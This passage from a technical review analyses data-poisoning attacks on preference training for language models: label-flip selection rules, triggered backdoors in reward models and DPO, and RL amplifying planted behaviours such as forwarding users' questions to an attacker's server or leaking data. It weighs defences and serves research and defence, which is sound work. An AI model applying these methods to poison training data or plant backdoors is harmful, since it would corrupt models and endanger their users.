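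On the Amazon data, the attack needed twice as many flips to fully succeed against the linear model as against the neural network. The two models had nearly the same test accuracy, 91.5% and 92.3%, but the neural network classified every training pair correctly, and the linear model only 92.3% of them. The linear model was probably more resistant because it has to find one set of weights that suits most of the data, whereas a network that can fit every label can also fit the flipped ones. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, though.

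The main results include no comparison with random flips, so they don't show how much the attacker gained by choosing which labels to flip. This omission matters little for the language experiment, since 90 random flips out of 30,000 would rarely involve the target. It matters more for the robot tasks, where the attacker flipped up to a tenth of the data.

Later work suggests that attackers could flip fewer labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* describes a method that starts with any set of flips and searches for a smaller set with the same effect. The reduction is greatest when the dataset is large relative to the number of features. Many different sets of flips can then produce the same total shift, so the first set an attacker finds is unlikely to be the smallest.

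*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* uses the greedy search described earlier, which selects flips by direction. When the flip budget was too small to reach the attacker's target policy, the researchers tried closer targets, from 90% of the way between the reference policy and the original target down to 10%, in steps of 10 percentage points. The flips still moved the trained policy well away from the clean one. A defender who tests only whether an attacker can reach the full target could therefore miss an attack that falls short of it but still does damage.

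### Four defences against chosen flips

Wu and colleagues also tested four existing defences, none of which worked consistently.

- Spectral outlier removal discards examples whose vectors stand out along the direction in which the data varies most.
- Loss outlier removal trains a model, discards the examples with the highest loss and trains again. They discarded 1.5 times as many pairs as the attacker had flipped.
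- Meta-Sift is a more elaborate method for finding and removing poisoned data.
- ALIBI adds random noise to the labels, so that no single label matters much, and then corrects for the noise statistically.

The language experiments omitted Meta-Sift because it needs repeated training. The other three defenses had no significant effect there, even though the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of the labels. ALIBI did best elsewhere. On the Amazon data with 10% of labels flipped, it reduced the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and that of demotion attacks to about 40%. It also helped in two of the three robot tasks. Spectral removal was generally ineffective.

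Zhang and colleagues found that high-loss pairs were mostly flipped ones, but their flips were random. The closeness rule picks pairs that all favour the same kind of response. Once the model has learned that preference, the loss on these pairs falls and honest pairs with surprising labels replace them among the outliers, which is why removing loss outliers fails against this rule.

Changing how a dataset is collected may help more. The full dataset that the language data came from has about 330,000 pairs labelled by 70 people, so an average annotator supplied 1.4% of the labels. That is more than four times the share an attacker needed to flip on the smaller set, although an annotator can flip only the pairs they receive. Wu and colleagues recommend using many annotators who each label a small share, and taking a majority vote on every pair. In the robot and game tasks, attacks weakened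 rather slowly as attackers knew less of the data, so keeping some of it secret would give limited protection.

Asking annotators to confirm their earlier choices may not expose flips either. In an experiment by Wenbin Wu, 50 people chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of these swaps and often wrote a justification for the rejected response.

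### Flipping pairs to lengthen answers

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack meant to make a language model write longer answers without becoming less safe. Longer answers cost more to generate, and commercial providers commonly charge by length. The attack doesn't depend on one known response, so it comes closer to changing the model's general behavior than the single-target attack does.

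RankPoison chooses pairs in three steps. It first finds pairs in which the chosen response is shorter than the rejected one, so that flipping the label rewards length. It then keeps those with the smallest reward gaps under a clean reward model, which limits the damage to safety. Finally, it flips the pairs with the largest difference in length.

One experiment flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, or about 16,500 of its 330,000 pairs. It trained a LLaMA-7B reward model on these labels, then used the model for reinforcement learning. For comparison, it also flipped the same number of pairs at random from those in which the chosen response was shorter.

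| | No attack | Random flips | RankPoison | RankPoison without the reward-gap step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 | 116 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57% | 73% | 82% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 16.7% |

RankPoison added about 23 tokens to the average answer, roughly twice as many as the random flips. Without the reward-gap step, it added 53 tokens, five times as many as the random flips, but the share of harmful answers was more than double that with no attack. The random flips already favoured longer answers. Flips drawn from the whole dataset would have favoured longer answers in some pairs and shorter ones in others, so RankPoison's advantage over them would be larger.

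With 1% of labels flipped, RankPoison and random flipping each produced longer answers than the clean model less than half the time. RankPoison needed at least 3%, ten times the share that was enough to promote a single response on similar data. Much of this difference may arise because many clean pairs counteract a preference for length, while few affect the score of one particular response. The responses in almost every pair differ in length, and the clean reward model preferred the shorter one in 58% of test pairs.

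RankPoison's advantage over random flips also depended on the model and dataset. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, 69% of answers were longer with RankPoison, compared with 43% with random flips. With OPT-6.7B, another early open model, the figures were 50% and 44%, so the attack barely worked.

As a defence, Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss. The share of longer answers fell from 73% to 65%, but harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. The filter probably also removed unflipped safety labels. RankPoison's reward-gap step should make its flips hard to catch this way, because a pair with a gap near zero doesn't have an unusual loss under either label.

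### Choosing by score, gradient or diversity

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, compared three selection rules with random choice. They used 42,537 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with DPO to give harmful answers.

Their main rule trains a model on clean data and flips the pairs with the largest "DPO score", which is the reward gap under DPO's implicit reward. These are the pairs whose original labels the model has learned most confidently, so flipping them produces the largest prediction errors. (The paper's gradient formula attaches the same name to the prediction error before the flip, which would rank the pairs in the opposite order. The written description of the rule is clear that the largest gaps come first.)

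In most tests, the attacker also added a trigger to the prompt of each flipped pair. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2's answers were after five epochs.

| Labels flipped | Pairs | Random choice | Largest reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 213 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2,127 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

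By this measure, flipping 0.5% of the labels, chosen by reward gap, had as much effect as flipping 4% at random. By the researchers' other measure, the score from a clean reward model, flipping 1% by reward gap matched flipping 4% at random. At 0.1%, choosing labels by reward gap gave no clear advantage. The figures are noisy, since the rating for random flips was lower at 5% than at 4%. Reward models are usually trained for one epoch, but the shortest training run in the comparison was two, so it doesn't show how much choosing labels would reduce the number of flips needed in the usual case.

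Pathmanathan and colleagues compare their 0.5% with the roughly 4% that Rando and Tramèr needed to attack RLHF with a separate reward model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing which pairs to poison, because the training methods also differ. Pathmanathan and colleagues also point out that Rando and Tramèr gained nothing from choosing pairs with the largest reward difference. They suspect that RLHF's two training stages make it more robust to such attacks. If so, choosing pairs may not reduce the share an attacker needs to poison in a reward model's training data at all.

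The attack was far harder without a trigger. On Mistral, flipping 25% of the labels, chosen by reward gap, did about as much harm as flipping 50% at random, which leaves no information in the labels. Even with labels chosen this way, an attacker would need more than 10,000 flips.

The gradient rule flipped the pairs whose gradients had the largest component along the average gradient of the clean data. It beat random choice but did worse than the reward-gap rule. The researchers also combined the two rules, using gradients to pick a smaller set from the 5% of pairs with the largest gaps. With 1% of the data flipped on Mistral, this lowered the clean reward model's measure of poisoning from 4.57 to 2.82 after five epochs. With 4% flipped, it made no difference.

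This is weak evidence against choosing labels by gradient direction. The average clean-data gradient points toward what the developer wants the model to learn, which may not be the opposite of what the attacker wants. It also shrinks toward zero as training converges, and what remains may be mostly noise. A fairer test would compare each pair's gradient with the direction that produces harmful answers.

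The diversity rule took a larger set of pairs with large gaps, grouped them by prompt topic and drew evenly from each group. A longer version of the paper from 2024, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, gives the results for Mistral with ten groups and five epochs. When 0.5% of labels were flipped, the poisoning measure was 1.73 with grouping and 1.62 without. When 1% were flipped, it was 4.35 with grouping and 4.57 without. Topic diversity therefore made little difference. But prompts on different topics can still produce pairs that push the model in the same direction, so this experiment doesn't test the kind of redundancy that Muhamed and colleagues found in supervised fine-tuning.

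The reward-gap rule picked different pairs for different models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who chooses pairs with one model may therefore do no better against another than by picking pairs at random. For the same reason, defenders should rank suspicious pairs with the model they intend to train.

Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned pairs under every selection rule. Removing the 10% with the *lowest* loss didn't work well against random or gradient-chosen flips, but it caught about 60% of the pairs chosen by reward gap. By the end of training, the model had learned the attacker's labels on those pairs so well that their loss was unusually low.

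### Do the successful rules pick the pairs that theory predicts?

For a linear reward model, theory supports the reward-gap rule when the attacker wants to undo what the model has learned. A flip shifts the gradient by Δ, and the part of this shift that opposes the current weights w has length w·Δ/‖w‖ = d/‖w‖, where d is the reward gap. Flipping a pair with a gap of 4 therefore pushes against the learned weights 20 times as hard as flipping one with a gap of 0.2. This agrees with the rule's success in DPO and with RankPoison, where avoiding pairs with large gaps preserved most of the model's safety.

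A large gap also guarantees some representation distance, because the gap can't exceed ‖w‖ times the distance. A pair with a gap of 4, for example, must be at least 4/‖w‖ apart. But two responses can be far apart and still have a gap close to zero if they differ in a direction that doesn't affect the score.

One experiment contradicts this account. Wenbin Wu compared flipping the 30% of HH-RLHF pairs with the lowest reward gaps to flipping the 30% with the highest. Flipping the lowest-gap pairs nearly eliminated the average reward gap on test data and reversed the smaller model's preference on 40% of test pairs. Flipping the highest-gap pairs left the average gap largely intact and reversed the smaller model's preference on 23% of test pairs, about the same as flipping a random 30% of pairs.

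Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns more from low-margin pairs. That is true when labels aren't flipped, because the prediction error shrinks as the margin grows. But flipping a high-margin pair turns a small error into a large one, so flipping those pairs should have more effect. The method description doesn't specify which model supplied the margins, or whether "lowest" means closest to zero or most negative.

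Neither meaning would explain the damage. If the margins were near zero, theory predicts the flips would do little. If they were strongly negative, the clean model already disagreed with the original labels, so flipping them might even help. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), for example, reports that reversing labels that appeared to be wrong improved the reward model on validation data. Until someone repeats Wu's experiment with the margins clearly defined, defenders shouldn't assume that either close or clear pairs are safe to ignore.

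Closeness, distance and reward gap can all mislead an attacker who has a specific target. In the next example, the average response has the vector (0, 0), the target has (2, 0) and the current weights are (−1, 2). The last column shows how strongly a flip raises the target's score relative to the average response. It is the dot product of the target's vector with the difference between the two responses' vectors (rejected minus chosen), before any correction for curvature.

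| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response | Distance from rejected response to target | Representation distance | Reward gap | Push toward the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| C | (0, 3) | (0, −3) | 3.6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

The closeness rule ranks A and B equally, although flipping A does not help the target. Both responses in A resemble the target, so the effects of raising one and lowering the other cancel out. Ranking by distance or by reward gap puts C first, although flipping C does not help either. Flipping B works because its rejected response resembles the target and its chosen response does not. Closeness and distance are therefore useful together. Among pairs whose rejected response is a copy of the target, an attacker gains most from flipping those whose chosen response is far away in the target's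 direction.

Wu and colleagues ranked pairs by only one of their two responses, and did not report the representation distances or reward gaps of the pairs they flipped. Some of their rules may have favoured large gaps by accident. For example, when the goal was to promote the lowest-scoring outcome, choosing pairs by closeness in score meant flipping those whose rejected response also scored very low. RankPoison used reward gaps and length, and Pathmanathan and colleagues used reward gaps and gradient direction, but neither study reported representation distances. Responses that differ greatly in length may also have a large representation distance, but nobody checked this in the poisoned pairs.

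The closest evidence on distance comes from unpoisoned data. Shen and colleagues compared training on pairs with dissimilar responses to training on the same number of random pairs. The dissimilar pairs often gave better accuracy in the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference in models with a billion parameters or more. However, they measured similarity by the angle between embeddings from a separate text-embedding model, and this angle doesn't capture the length of the difference. To test distance properly, researchers would need to flip equal numbers of pairs with large and small distances, measured in the reward model, while holding the reward gap and the direction fixed.

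## Pairs tied to a trigger, and what survives reinforcement learning

A few hundred poisoned preference pairs containing a trigger can make a reward model misjudge most responses whenever the trigger appears, probably because clean data seldom contains the trigger and so few clean pairs counteract the change. But a corrupted reward model often fails to corrupt the language model, because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the language model writes. Later training strengthens a planted behaviour if the language model already shows it occasionally and it earns more reward than the alternatives.

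### Why a trigger could need so few pairs

Poison has more effect in directions that few clean pairs cover, because the Hessian is small there. A trigger gives the attacker such a direction only if the backbone represents the combination of the trigger and a kind of response. The trigger is in the prompt, which both responses share, so if it only added the same vector to both representations, that vector would cancel in h_chosen − h_rejected and the score head could learn nothing from it.

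Suppose the safe response's vector minus the harmful one's is (1, 0) without the trigger and (1, 1) with it. Training on clean data has given the score head weights of (1.39, 0), so the model gives the safe response an 80% chance of being preferred in both cases. The attacker adds triggered pairs with the harmful response labelled as chosen, so the chosen response's vector minus the rejected one's is (−1, −1) in these pairs.

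Each poisoned pair lowers both weights. The clean pairs soon restore the first weight but don't change the second, because their second coordinate is zero. Once the second weight falls below −1.39, the model prefers the harmful response whenever the trigger appears and still prefers the safe one otherwise. At a learning rate of 0.01, with one pair per update, this takes about 214 poisoned pairs, whether there are 10,000 clean pairs or a million. Without a trigger, the attacker would need the labels favouring the harmful response to outnumber those favouring the safe one. If 80% of 10,000 clean pairs favour the safe response, that takes more than 6,000 poisoned pairs.

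If this explanation is right, poisoned pairs tied to a trigger should not reduce accuracy on ordinary prompts. Their number should matter more than their share of the data, and triggers that are common in clean data should work less well.

### Triggered labels in a reward model

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr studied an annotator who adds a trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response as better. They simulated this by adding the trigger to some prompts in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and flipping those pairs' labels, then trained reward models based on Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often these models still scored the safer response higher when the trigger was present.

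| Share poisoned | Pairs (approx.) | 7B, random pairs | 7B, pairs with the largest reward gaps | 13B, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.3% | – | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 49.1% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 42.3% | 43.7% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 38.2% | 29.0% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 30.4% | 29.1% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 28.2% | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 26.9% | 28.4% |

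Reversing every ranking would lower a model's accuracy from 73% to 27%. Poisoning 212 random pairs took the 7B model about two-thirds of the way to that full reversal, and poisoning 5% of the data took it nearly all the way. Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at 74% to 75%, as the explanation predicts.

Selecting the pairs with the largest reward gaps under a clean reward model helped little, though the same rule later worked well for DPO. The selected pairs did worse than random pairs at a 0.5% poisoning rate, better at 3% and about the same at other rates. The gain at 3% may be noise, since the 13B model reached 29.5% with random pairs. Poisoning only prompts about one harmful topic also gave results close to random selection.

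One possible reason is that the pairs all share the trigger. Once the model has learned what the trigger means from the first few pairs, its errors on the rest shrink, however clear the original labels were. This is a guess, because Rando and Tramèr did not measure errors during training.

### How success grows with the share of poison in DPO

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) attacked 22 language models trained with DPO. In their main attack, they edited the chosen response to mention a particular company, politician or political topic, and added a trigger to the prompt. They measured success by how much more often the trained model mentioned the name when the trigger was present.

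They varied the share of poisoned pairs in HH-RLHF from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line with the share. For Llama-3-8B and one company name, the fitted line was

ln(mention rate) = 143.37 × share − 7.41

Each additional percentage point of poison therefore multiplied the mention rate by about four.

| Share poisoned | Pairs out of 160,800 | Mention rate from the fitted line |
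|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 161 | 0.07% |
| 1% | 1,608 | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4,824 | 4.5% |
| 5% | 8,040 | 79% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a small amount of poison can change behaviour dramatically. Their formula suggests the opposite for this model, because the predicted mention rate stays below 1% until the share of poison approaches 2%. The rate then rises steeply, which is dangerous for a defender because an attack that appears to have failed at 2% may work most of the time with only two or three times as many pairs. The formula must stop working a little above 5%, where it would predict a rate over 100%.

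The share of poisoned pairs alone poorly predicts how often an attack succeeds. When 3% of the pairs were poisoned, the average success rate over four names was 82% for Qwen-1.5-14B and under 1% for Yi-1.5-9B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less so in others.

The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers with the same company name and the same share of poisoned data, and success rates on Llama-3-8B ranged from 5% to 97%. Phrases unrelated to the conversation worked best, while an ordinary polite word barely worked on either of the two models. This supports the idea that clean data weakens triggers that already appear in it.

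Rarity alone can't explain which triggers work. One unusual string of punctuation worked on only 2% of prompts with Qwen-1.5-14B. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to plant triggers in web-browsing agents. With 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger that resembled normal page text succeeded 98% of the time, while a random-looking one of the same length succeeded only 8% of the time. Poisoning 25% of the data raised the random-looking trigger's success rate to 59%.

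A random string is surely rarer in clean data than ordinary page text. So the model also has to recognise the trigger easily as a single feature, which is difficult when the trigger is a long string without linguistic structure. In the two-coordinate example, likewise, the attack works only because the backbone already gives the triggered pairs a separate coordinate. Rando and Tramèr found that seven different triggers all worked on their reward models, perhaps because the triggers were short.

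Triggers can also be broader than one fixed string. Fu and colleagues attached a year to every prompt and poisoned only the pairs with the two latest years. On Llama-3-8B, an automatic helpfulness score fell from 63 to 27 for the poisoned years, and to 28 and 32 for two later years not in the training data. *GREAT* (2025) studies RLHF backdoors that respond to unseen triggers of the same general kind. Searching a dataset for one suspicious string would be a weak defence against either kind of backdoor.

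### Promoting a name without a trigger

Baumgärtner and colleagues put the rare feature in the response instead of the prompt. Their injected pairs promote mentions of a company or group in a chosen tone, and HH-RLHF contains few such mentions. Because the name can appear in just one of the two responses, it doesn't cancel when one response's vector is subtracted from the other's.

They compared reward models trained on different mixtures of the three kinds of injected pair described at the start. In the table's "basic" pairs, a wanted mention is preferred to an originally rejected response. The "contrast" pairs are an equal mixture of the other two kinds, in both of which the rejected response is a mention in the wrong tone. The figures are averages over six names and two tones on HH-RLHF.

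| Injected pairs | Wanted mention beats the response people preferred | Right tone beats wrong tone | Response people preferred beats a wrong-tone mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% | 78% |
| 1,000 basic | 99.6% | 62% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 basic and 1,000 contrast | 88% | 92% | 79% |
| 500 basic and 500 contrast | 86% | 58% | 21% |

With only basic pairs, the reward model learned to reward the name in almost any tone, even though every chosen response had the right tone. This happened because both the name and the tone distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one in a basic pair, and the name is easier to learn. When both responses contain the name, its effect largely cancels, so these pairs teach the model about tone, which basic pairs mostly fail to do.

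Adding contrast pairs slightly weakened the preference for the name but made it specific. Halving both groups barely changed the preference for the name but removed most of the sensitivity to tone. A broad change can therefore need fewer pairs than a precise one. The researchers always added the two kinds of contrast pair together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The preference also spread to similar names. A reward model poisoned to favour praise of Coca-Cola chose the promotional response in 97% of comparisons, and still did so in 86% after the researchers replaced the name with Pepsi. Testing for bias toward one company might therefore reveal an attack that promotes its competitor.

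### When a corrupted reward model fails to corrupt the policy

Rando and Tramèr used their poisoned reward models to train language models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They gave the models 224 test prompts with the trigger and measured how harmful the answers were. The backdoor generally emerged only when about 5% of the pairs were poisoned, ten times the share that was enough to corrupt the reward model. It also emerged at 3% if PPO ran for two epochs or if the attacker poisoned only prompts about one topic, but the single-topic backdoor seldom spread to other topics.

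The reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts doesn't explain the jump, since it was 30.4% with 4% poison and 28.2% with 5%, yet only 5% produced a working backdoor. Two other things grow with the share of poison, and the experiment didn't separate their effects. The reward model becomes more confident in its reversed judgements, so harmful answers get a larger bonus. PPO also reuses the prompts from the preference data, so the trigger appears more often during training and the language model has more chances to receive that bonus.

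The objective with the KL penalty shows how a reward bonus and a starting probability combine. At its optimum, the policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If every response that shows some behaviour scores higher than every other response by an amount a, training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by

e^(a/β)

With β = 0.1, a reward bonus of 0.69 raises a behaviour from 0.1% of responses to 50%, while a bonus of 0.2 raises it only to about 0.7%. So a reward model can rank the harmful response first every time and still have little effect on the policy if the score difference is small compared with β.

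At the optimum, even a very rare behaviour can become common. A behaviour that starts in one in a million responses would need a bonus of 1.38, only twice as large. But in a real training run, the model learns only from the responses it samples. If it samples 500,000, there is a 61% chance that none of them shows a one-in-a-million behaviour, in which case the corrupted reward cannot reinforce it.

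The attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, name and tone, and failed in the other six. In ten of the successful combinations, the mention the attacker wanted appeared in at least 95% of responses. The researchers trained the language model by repeatedly keeping the best of 32 responses. Each round can multiply the rate of a rare behaviour by at most about 32, if the next model reproduces the rate among the selected responses.

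| Aim and dataset | Reward model prefers the wanted mention | Rate in responses before reinforcement learning | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise refugees, HH-RLHF | 95% | 3.1% | 99.7% |
| Criticise Shell, HH-RLHF | 87% | 1.5% | 52% |
| Praise Coca-Cola, Stanford Human Preferences | 94% | 3.2% | 6.1% |
| Criticise Shell, Stanford Human Preferences | 92% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Criticise Pfizer, HH-RLHF | 77% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

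The attack that praised refugees and the one that praised Coca-Cola began with similar reward models and similar rates but ended very differently. The first column compares the wanted mention with only the response people preferred. To survive a round, a response has to beat all 31 others, including any that the reward model scores highly for unrelated reasons. A strong preference in pairwise tests is therefore weaker evidence about the policy than it looks.

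Baumgärtner and colleagues report that the attack worked whenever the language model's starting rate was above 5.3%, and that, with one exception, it failed when the reward model preferred the wanted mention less than 82.8% of the time. The second attack in the table started at 1.5% and ended above 50%, so a starting rate below 5.3% isn't necessarily safe.

In these experiments, the attacker's responses were also in the supervised fine-tuning data, which raised the starting rates. A clean language model would probably start much lower. Clean models in PoisonBench, for example, mentioned Tesla in about 5 of 8,552 answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues also used a clean reward model to score the poisoned language model's responses. It seldom chose a response with a mention the attacker wanted until most of the candidates contained one. They therefore recommend taking the fine-tuning data and the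 reward model's data from different sources.

Rando and Tramèr's attack has a similar weak point, since it assumes that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for PPO. If the prompts came from elsewhere, the trigger would rarely or never appear during PPO, and the backdoor would have to spread from the reward model to the language model in some other way. Some attacks need much less poisoned data to reach the policy. Wu and colleagues' attack did so with 1% of labels flipped, but it promoted one known response.

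A similar gap can occur in DPO. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained with DPO on HH-RLHF with 10% poisoned pairs learned to give the attacker's responses higher probabilities than the alternatives, but this carried over only partly to what they wrote for new prompts. DPO's loss depends on the relative probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so the attacker's response can become more likely than the other while both remain far less likely than the response the model actually writes.

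### Count or share

If clean pairs without the trigger don't counteract poisoned ones, adding more of them shouldn't protect a model. In the best test so far, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to make every model produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

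The same pattern held in supervised fine-tuning. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success rate. Varying the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result.

The design of the fine-tuning experiment closely matches the explanation above. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, they added harmless instructions as clean examples and kept the number of refusals of harmful requests equal to the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data doesn't dilute a trigger, but it didn't test whether adding more clean data that contradicts the attack would.

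Batch size helps explain why the number of poisoned examples matters. With a fixed batch size, doubling the clean data doubles the number of steps, but each poisoned example still contributes just as much to its own batch. If each step used the whole dataset, doubling the clean data would halve each poisoned example's weight in the average gradient. Muhamed and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, described earlier, showed the same dependence on batch size.

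Souly and colleagues also found that putting many poisoned examples in the same batch made each one less effective. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poisoned examples.

Rando and Tramèr came to the opposite conclusion. Two epochs of PPO with 3% poison gave the language model more triggered prompts in total than one epoch with 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor, so they judged the share of triggered prompts to matter more than the number. However, the reward models in the two runs also differed. The one trained with 3% poison was right on 38% of triggered pairs, and the one trained with 5% was right on 28%. The weaker backdoor may therefore have come from a less corrupted reward model.

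None of the experiments by Rando and Tramèr, Baumgärtner and colleagues, or Fu and colleagues kept the number of poisoned pairs fixed while adding clean ones, so their results can't settle whether the number or the share matters more for preference data. Reward models usually train for one epoch with a fixed batch size, which suggests that the number matters more when the trigger is absent from clean data. If an attack has no trigger, adding clean data adds pairs that contradict it, so the share should matter more.

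The numbers don't carry over from one kind of training to another. When Fu and colleagues moved their attack from DPO to supervised fine-tuning, the average success rate rose from 4% to 86% for Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, and from 43% to 95% for Llama-3-8B. A supervised example teaches the model directly to write the attacker's response, while a preference pair teaches only that one response is better than another. The figure of 250 poisoned documents or fine-tuning examples is therefore a poor guide to how many preference pairs an attacker needs.

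### When later training strengthens the effect

Reinforcement learning can also make a behaviour common when it almost never appeared before. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned supervised fine-tuning data so that a model sometimes forwarded the user's question to the attacker's server. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The reward came from an untampered check against the correct answer, with no preference pairs or reward model.

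After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server in at most 0.2% of responses. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 40% to 98% on the kinds of task used in training and 13% to 30% on other questions. With a trigger, the rate on held-out questions rose from about 1% to 30% for Qwen3-8B, and to 73% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the trigger, it stayed at 0% for Qwen3-8B and around 7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

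The behaviour spread because the server returned correct answers, which earned more reward than the model's own attempts. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and strengthens those that beat the group's average. On a hard question, a single response that contacts the server may be the only correct one in its group. In one run, the share of correct answers rose from 44% to 97% while the share of responses that used the server rose from 2% to 97%.

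Reinforcement learning could also strengthen other content that came with the correct answer. When the server added examples of insecure code to its replies, Qwen3-8B learned to copy them. By the end of training, it wrote insecure code in 72% of its answers to new coding prompts, up from 6%, even when it didn't contact the server. A model trained the same way without poison stayed at 2%. In another test, the server added a product recommendation, which Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to repeat.

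Training can amplify a behaviour only if the model already produces it often enough for it to be sampled. A second version of Qwen3-8B, with less poison in its fine-tuning data, showed no amplification after 600 steps. In one of the published configurations, each step samples 64 responses, so a behaviour with a rate of 0.2% appears about once every eight steps. At a hundredth of that rate, it would appear about once every 800 steps.

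Lai and colleagues also compared attacks with and without a trigger on Qwen3-8B. The triggered behaviour appeared abruptly at 40 to 45 poisoned examples, while the attack without a trigger needed about 3,000 to reach a similar level. They suggest that the attack without a trigger has to overcome the model's tendency to answer directly on all inputs, whereas few training prompts contain the trigger. This is similar to the clean coverage explanation, and the roughly seventyfold difference is the strongest evidence for it so far.

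The comparison is about examples in supervised fine-tuning, though, and the paper doesn't specify whether the researchers measured the behaviour before or after reinforcement learning. The counts also aren't minimums. The paper also reports amplification on Qwen3-8B with 30 triggered examples and with 500 untriggered ones, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 with nine triggered examples. Boisvert and colleagues found a similarly abrupt change in agents that use software tools, without any reinforcement learning. Their attack never worked with 40 poisoned examples, but it worked 1% of the time with 80 and 97% with 100.

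Reinforcement learning does not remove a backdoor if the reward never penalizes it. Boisvert and colleagues used GRPO to train a poisoned agent that leaked user data in 99.7% of triggered tests. They trained it on 200 clean tasks and rewarded only task completion. After three epochs, the agent's completion rate had risen from 35% to 45%, and the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time. The trigger never appeared in this training, and even if it had, leaking the data would not have reduced the reward, because the agent could still have completed its task.

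Lai and colleagues expect training to suppress a planted behaviour that lowers the reward. But the model must show the behaviour during training, and a secret trigger can prevent it from doing so. Continued training on clean text did slowly weaken a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

A poisoned reward model can supply the extra reward needed to amplify a behaviour, even a useless one. The second stage of Rando and Tramèr's attack and the repeated rounds in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments both work this way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same process for accidental flaws, which a model can come to exploit systematically under strong optimization. Replacing the reward model with an automatic check removes this route but does not rule out others. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026)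 reports that, in training with such checks, a small amount of poisoned data was enough to plant a trigger that bypasses a model's safety training.

Testing a model only before reinforcement learning can therefore miss the problem. If a behaviour occurs in 0.2% of responses, a test with 500 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it. If the behaviour depends on an unknown trigger, even a much larger test may miss it. Lai and colleagues recommend monitoring what models do, especially how they use tools, during and after reinforcement learning, because the behaviour may be common enough to notice by then.

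## What normalizing each pair's update does to leverage

NormBT divides each pair's loss weight by its representation distance, so a pair no longer causes a larger update just because its two responses are far apart. This reduces the influence of poisoned pairs whose responses are far apart and increases the influence of those whose responses are nearly identical. Whether it makes an attack harder or easier depends on which clean pairs counteract the attack. Nobody seems to have tested NormBT against poisoned data, so these conclusions come mostly from arithmetic. The effect may fade if training runs for many epochs.

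### How NormBT sets the weight

Xie and colleagues wanted the size of an update to depend mainly on how wrong the model is. The exact way to achieve this would be to divide each pair's loss by its full sensitivity, ‖∇d‖, which would leave a gradient exactly as long as the prediction error. But that requires an extra backward pass through the network for each pair. Representation distance costs almost nothing, because the model computes both vectors anyway when it scores the responses. The loss for a pair therefore becomes

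−weight · log σ(d), where weight = μ / (‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖ + ε)

ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. μ is a running average of the representation distance (not the coherence, which the same letter stood for earlier). After each batch, the training program updates it:

new μ = 0.9 · old μ + 0.1 · average distance in the batch

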